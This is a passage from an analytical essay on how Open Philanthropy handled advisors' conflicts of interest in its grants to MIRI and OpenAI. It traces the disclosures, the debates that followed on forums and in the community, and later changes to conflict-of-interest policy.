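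Soares attributed the disagreement to two larger questions. He thought that making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than the advisors expected. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first. A review of individual papers could not settle either question. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but mostly reasonable, and noted that the two papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to logical induction, a result it considered more significant.

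### Christiano's ties and the advisors' own agenda

Open Philanthropy said it steered the review towards recent work to see what newer staff could do, since a larger grant would pay for more of them. It also said it wanted to minimise "any confusion or conflicts of interest" that could arise from older papers, some of which Christiano might have co-written.

This was a sensible precaution, but Christiano stayed on the review and was the only advisor to assess logical induction. Removing him would have deprived Open Philanthropy of the advisor who knew the subject best. Open Philanthropy mentioned only his deeper understanding as a reason for his optimism, but his past collaboration could also explain it.

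The precaution may also have hurt MIRI. Soares's list of MIRI's top results included another paper, about whether players in a game can hold beliefs that allow for what their opponents will actually do. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" from external reviewers, well above the chance he gave any of the four papers they read. The paper used a mathematical tool that Christiano had helped develop in a 2015 paper with two MIRI researchers. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it left the paper out, so the link to Christiano may not have been the reason.

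A less obvious conflict of interest ran in the opposite direction. All four advisors had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Open Philanthropy was asking them how a rival agenda compared. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant did not treat this as a conflict. It matters even if everyone acted in good faith, because the advisors presumably already found their own agenda more promising.

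In the published reviews, for example, one advisor, when asked for better approaches than the one in the paper on delays, suggested several papers, including one by Christiano and three by Steinhardt, but warned that this was "a very biased sampling of the literature".

The external reviewers had no stake in the advisors' own agenda and were at least as harsh about the two published papers on logical uncertainty, so that agenda probably did not distort the finding of limited progress. The judgement that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce risk is less well supported, because the external reviewers were not asked about it. It came from the advisors and from staff who relied on them.

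### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy had expected to renew the grant at about the same level and reassess MIRI after two years. Instead, in October 2017, it recommended $3.75 million over three years. A year earlier, it had rejected a two-year grant of $1.5 million a year. The new grant was close to that annual amount and larger in total.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to two developments. Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants for AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation. Before that, it had found no comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

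The advisors had not changed their minds, and the balance of their opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". It increased its funding anyway because it now saw a stronger case that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. One enthusiastic expert can support such a modest claim even when most others disagree. But a funder that keeps consulting experts will probably find an enthusiast eventually, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked.

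The renewal is good evidence that the staff could overrule the advisors' general view. But the advisors still helped to decide whose opinion counted, because one of the reviewer's qualifications was that at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors rated the reviewer as an outstanding researcher.

Open Philanthropy also left part of the judgement to MIRI's other donors. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the grant covered half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, on condition that MIRI raised the other half elsewhere. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years, this time with the amount set by a committee on support for effective altruism organisations. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

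## The 2017 OpenAI grant and the disclosure of conflicts

In March 2017, six months after MIRI announced its $500,000 grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, sixty times as much in total. The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work, most of which was then research to advance the state of the art in AI.

Open Philanthropy thought the funding would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". As part of the partnership, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

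OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the broader proposal of a partnership. The idea therefore seems to have come from Open Philanthropy, though it did not say who there first suggested it.

### The case for a partnership

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an industry laboratory, meaning one outside universities and government. The laboratory had to be working explicitly towards transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Open Philanthropy thought such laboratories could make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. It also thought they would have a say in policy if transformative AI looked close.

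Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, as long as there was promising work to do, and for high-quality basic research. He also wanted intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause.

When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasised distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might turn out well, but also that keeping some breakthroughs secure might be important. OpenAI later published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement. It still expected the two organisations to start from different assumptions, and saw this as a reason to talk regularly.

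Open Philanthropy knew that the size of the grant would surprise people. It wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", but it gave some reasons. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a position from which it could respond to many situations over a bet on one line of research. And OpenAI had other large sources of money, so it would not depend too heavily on one funder.

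The argument about timing relies on the 2016 forecast, which was based on the odds that Amodei and other advisors had given Karnofsky. These advisors therefore began to influence the grant before anyone proposed it.

### What the advisors contributed

Open Philanthropy concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, best fitted its conditions. It based this conclusion "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". A third company, Vicarious, might also have qualified, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to be confident. During the investigation, its staff discussed the grant again with the advisors, and with OpenAI's leaders, safety organisations and other AI laboratories.

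Open Philanthropy did not say which advisors held which views. Of the four known advisors, Amodei and Christiano were now at OpenAI, while Olah and Steinhardt had been elsewhere the year before. The published account does not show whether Olah and Steinhardt also put OpenAI in the top two, which would have given the judgement support from people with no job there. If the judgement came mainly from Amodei and Christiano, Open Philanthropy was relying on two employees to assess their own employer.

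### Three ties, three possible biases

Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships in two sentences near the end of its account. It said that OpenAI researchers Amodei and Christiano were both technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and that they "live in the same house as Holden [Karnofsky]". Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Amodei's and Christiano's jobs at OpenAI could bias their advice. They had chosen to work there, so they presumably already thought well of the laboratory. General support could also pay for their research. Judging whether OpenAI employed top talent meant judging their colleagues and themselves, and they might have hesitated to tell a prospective funder about their employer's weaknesses. But they knew things about the laboratory that an outsider would have struggled to find out.

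The shared house could affect how Karnofsky used the advice. People find it hard to discount the opinion of someone they live with, and harder to turn down a grant to that person's employer. Colleagues also have no notes to check from conversations at home.

The engagement gave Karnofsky a possible personal interest in Amodei's success, whatever Amodei advised. Keeping Amodei out of the discussions would have prevented an employee from judging his employer, but it would not have resolved this possible conflict. The conflict also continued after Open Philanthropy approved the money, because Karnofsky would then help oversee a laboratory that employed his future brother-in-law and another housemate.

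Open Philanthropy also counted personal ties as an advantage. It expected the "informal relationships" between people at the two organisations, both in San Francisco, to help them communicate, which makes sense for a partnership that depended on persuasion. But these ties also made it difficult for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially.

Open Philanthropy did not mention any recusal in its account of the grant. Someone may have recused themselves privately, since Open Philanthropy named neither the grant investigator nor the people who made the final decision. For the much smaller MIRI grant, it had explained how it tried to limit one conflict of interest, and had paid eight academics to review papers. It described no comparable precaution or outside review for the OpenAI grant. The conversations with other organisations may have served as a check, but Open Philanthropy did not report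 what those organisations thought of the grant.

### The first critics

Criticism began within weeks. Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that a second leading laboratory would make a race with DeepMind more likely and leave both with less time for safety. He noted that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley combined.

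On 4 April 2017, Sarah Constantin wrote in a comment on the post that Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant ever to an organisation that employed two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates, and that "from the outside, this looks like nepotism". Constantin also objected that Open Philanthropy had not surveyed the people and groups working on AI safety, and had named OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories without discussing Google Brain, Facebook or Baidu.

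Another commenter found it hard to see how a fair reading of the conditions could put OpenAI on the list but not Facebook, whose AI laboratory described its aim as understanding and developing systems with human-level intelligence. This is a good objection to the judgement behind the list, which Open Philanthropy took largely from its advisors. But a longer list might not have changed the grant. A commenter called Aceso Under Glass pointed out that the other major players were companies or government bodies that could not take donations. OpenAI was a nonprofit and had asked for money. The advisors' opinion therefore probably mattered less for choosing between laboratories than for deciding whether a partnership with OpenAI was worth $30 million.

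On 5 April Constantin wrote that a fairer process could use personal relationships to find candidates but should use an impersonal test to choose between them. Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with Amodei, replied that Open Philanthropy's grants were meant to change as much as possible, and were never meant to be prizes in a fair competition. That answers the complaint about fairness, but a funder that cares only about results still needs an accurate view of the grantee, and personal ties can distort that view too.

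Hoffman wrote that the ties wouldn't seem bad in isolation, and that the MIRI grant had involved just as many. He worried more about a strategy of giving money to whoever already had the most in order to influence them.

Christiano joined the discussion too, speaking only for himself. He thought Hoffman overstated how much an extra laboratory would harm cooperation, and argued that a well-intentioned one might even improve it. He also agreed that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment at the time. This was candid for an employee to write in public, and it fits Open Philanthropy's reasoning, since Karnofsky was joining the board partly to encourage alignment work.

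### Why most disclosures disappeared

Until August 2017, five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy included relationship disclosures in its public accounts of grants. After that, it generally made them only inside the organisation, and it removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few, either because people had already discussed them publicly or because readers needed them to understand the basic case for a grant.

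The OpenAI disclosure was still online in 2024. Both exceptions could apply to it, because Constantin and others had discussed the ties in April and the case for the grant depended heavily on Karnofsky.

Because of this change, the lack of a disclosure in Open Philanthropy's other grant accounts does not show that there was no relationship, even for grants made before August 2017. For example, two unnamed advisors recommended the May 2017 grant to Percy Liang at Stanford, and Open Philanthropy might have published a disclosure about either of them and later deleted it.

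Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for its approach. Some disclosures had seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees. It also did not want to rule out grants to people its staff knew, because investigators with deep experience in a field tend to know the people in it. Refusing such grants would mean missing "some of our best chances at impact".

The second reason supports making the grants, but not keeping the relationships private. Open Philanthropy could have published the ties and funded the same people, as it did with OpenAI. Privacy is the better argument for the change, especially for grantees who never chose to work for a public-facing funder. But outsiders can no longer check how the organisation handles a conflict, and must trust that the people approving the grant are independent enough to handle it. That is hard to do when the conflict involves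 the executive director, because his colleagues all work for him.

The change also came soon after Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). GiveWell continued to disclose relationships in a public list, which it was still updating in February 2024 (GiveWell, 2013). The list includes an outside consultant's professional ties to a grantee's leaders, and a consultant is about the closest thing at GiveWell to a technical advisor.

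### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

The grant came up again in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, Young (2023) invited readers to propose reforms. On 18 January a user called Muireall suggested that institutions should be stricter about avoiding apparent conflicts of interest, as well as disclosing them, for example by having grant reviewers recuse themselves from judging their housemates' proposals. The suggestion was one of the highest-rated in the thread.

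Nathan Young guessed that this already happened. Muireall doubted it and cited the OpenAI grant, adding that nothing in Open Philanthropy's description suggested that Karnofsky or the two advisors had kept "at any remove" from the investigation or the decision. Young did not see the problem at first because he assumed that everyone in the disclosure worked for Open Philanthropy. Muireall explained that Amodei and Christiano had worked for OpenAI, which received the money. Other readers probably misread the disclosure too, since an active member of the community did so after seeing it quoted.

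Young also asked whether the grant had been improper in hindsight. On 19 January Muireall declined to give an opinion, but argued that apparent conflicts of interest weaken trust in institutions and set a bad example even if everyone behaves well. Muireall added that a rule against them would spare people from having to judge how suspicious each case looked.

Strict recusal would have left Open Philanthropy with two of its four known advisors, Olah and Steinhardt, to judge its largest AI grant. The practical loss would probably have been fairly small, because Open Philanthropy could still have interviewed Amodei and Christiano for facts as employees of the applicant.

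A few weeks later, on 9 February, *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* (Kaufman, 2023) asked organisations in the movement to publish their rules, so that people worried about a case could see what was supposed to happen. Kaufman credited Open Philanthropy with sharing its disclosure policy but could not find its full conflict policy. Peter Wildeford of the research group Rethink Priorities shared his organisation's policies and cautioned that having a written policy matters less than detecting conflicts and enforcing the rules. In April 2024 Aaron Gertler commented in the thread that Open Philanthropy had published a summary of its policy.

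### What the current policy covers

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* applies to "all Coefficient Giving team members". Grant investigators have to disclose ties such as family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support and former employers. The legal team then recommends what to do. It may tell the grant's other approvers about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer, or have the investigator withdraw, depending on how serious the conflict is and whether someone else could do the review.

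Coefficient Giving's public summary of its rules does not mention outside advisors. It defines grant investigators as everyone "investigating or recommending grants", and the two advisors who looked at Liang's proposal recommended it to Dewey. But the organisation normally uses "recommend" for its own formal advice to funders, so an advisor probably falls outside the definition. The internal rules may be clearer.

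Karnofsky's position would be easier to classify. In a 2025 version of the policy, Open Philanthropy gave the example of a team member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Coefficient Giving now also discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member's duty of loyalty can conflict with a funder's job. It suggests that they attend as observers or offer detailed feedback instead, though it allows board service under certain conditions. A board seat was the central feature of the OpenAI grant. These later policies don't show which rules applied in March 2017.

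Some foundations go further. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Disclosure of Affiliations* describes a general duty for directors, managers and staff to leave discussions of grantees with whom they or their relatives have a relationship. The foundation also publishes those relationships, so outsiders can see the conflicts that recusal is meant to guard against.

### What followed

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review of the partnership each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It wanted to know whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI had become a positive force for reducing risk. It did not promise to publish these reviews, and none is known to have been published. Its account of the grant still contained no results in April 2024.

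Karnofsky discussed the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in the episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, but not that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought it had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than another company in its place probably would have. He also stressed that the grant had bought a role in OpenAI's early decisions. He gave no example of a decision that his presence had changed, so he defended the grant more than he evaluated it.

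Amodei and his sister Daniela were among a group of early OpenAI employees who left in late 2020 to found Anthropic. According to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, the group was partly concerned that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety research. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, was still on OpenAI's board. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, writes that he resigned in autumn 2021 because of a potential conflict over her role in founding Anthropic.

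Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman reported the move in February, and Anthropic confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of powerful models. These later jobs are not evidence of anyone's motives in 2017, because Anthropic did not exist then. Its founders later left OpenAI, the grant's recipient, to start it.

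Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He later became a senior technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed him to its board. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

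He was once again advising an outside body while holding a position at OpenAI. This time the OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal from model evaluations extends to the models of OpenAI's competitors, whose test results could also matter to OpenAI. It also excludes him from something that had been part of his work for the government.

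The public record of the 2017 grant shows disclosure of conflicts but no recusal. Disclosure lets a conflicted advisor keep advising, but everyone else must judge how much to discount the advice. An advisor's recusal removes that problem because there is no advice to discount. A government agency that tests companies' models has more reason to accept losing the advice than a private funder choosing where to give, and more staff to take over the work. But Open Philanthropy also had other advisors in 2017, and it never explained publicly why disclosure was enough.
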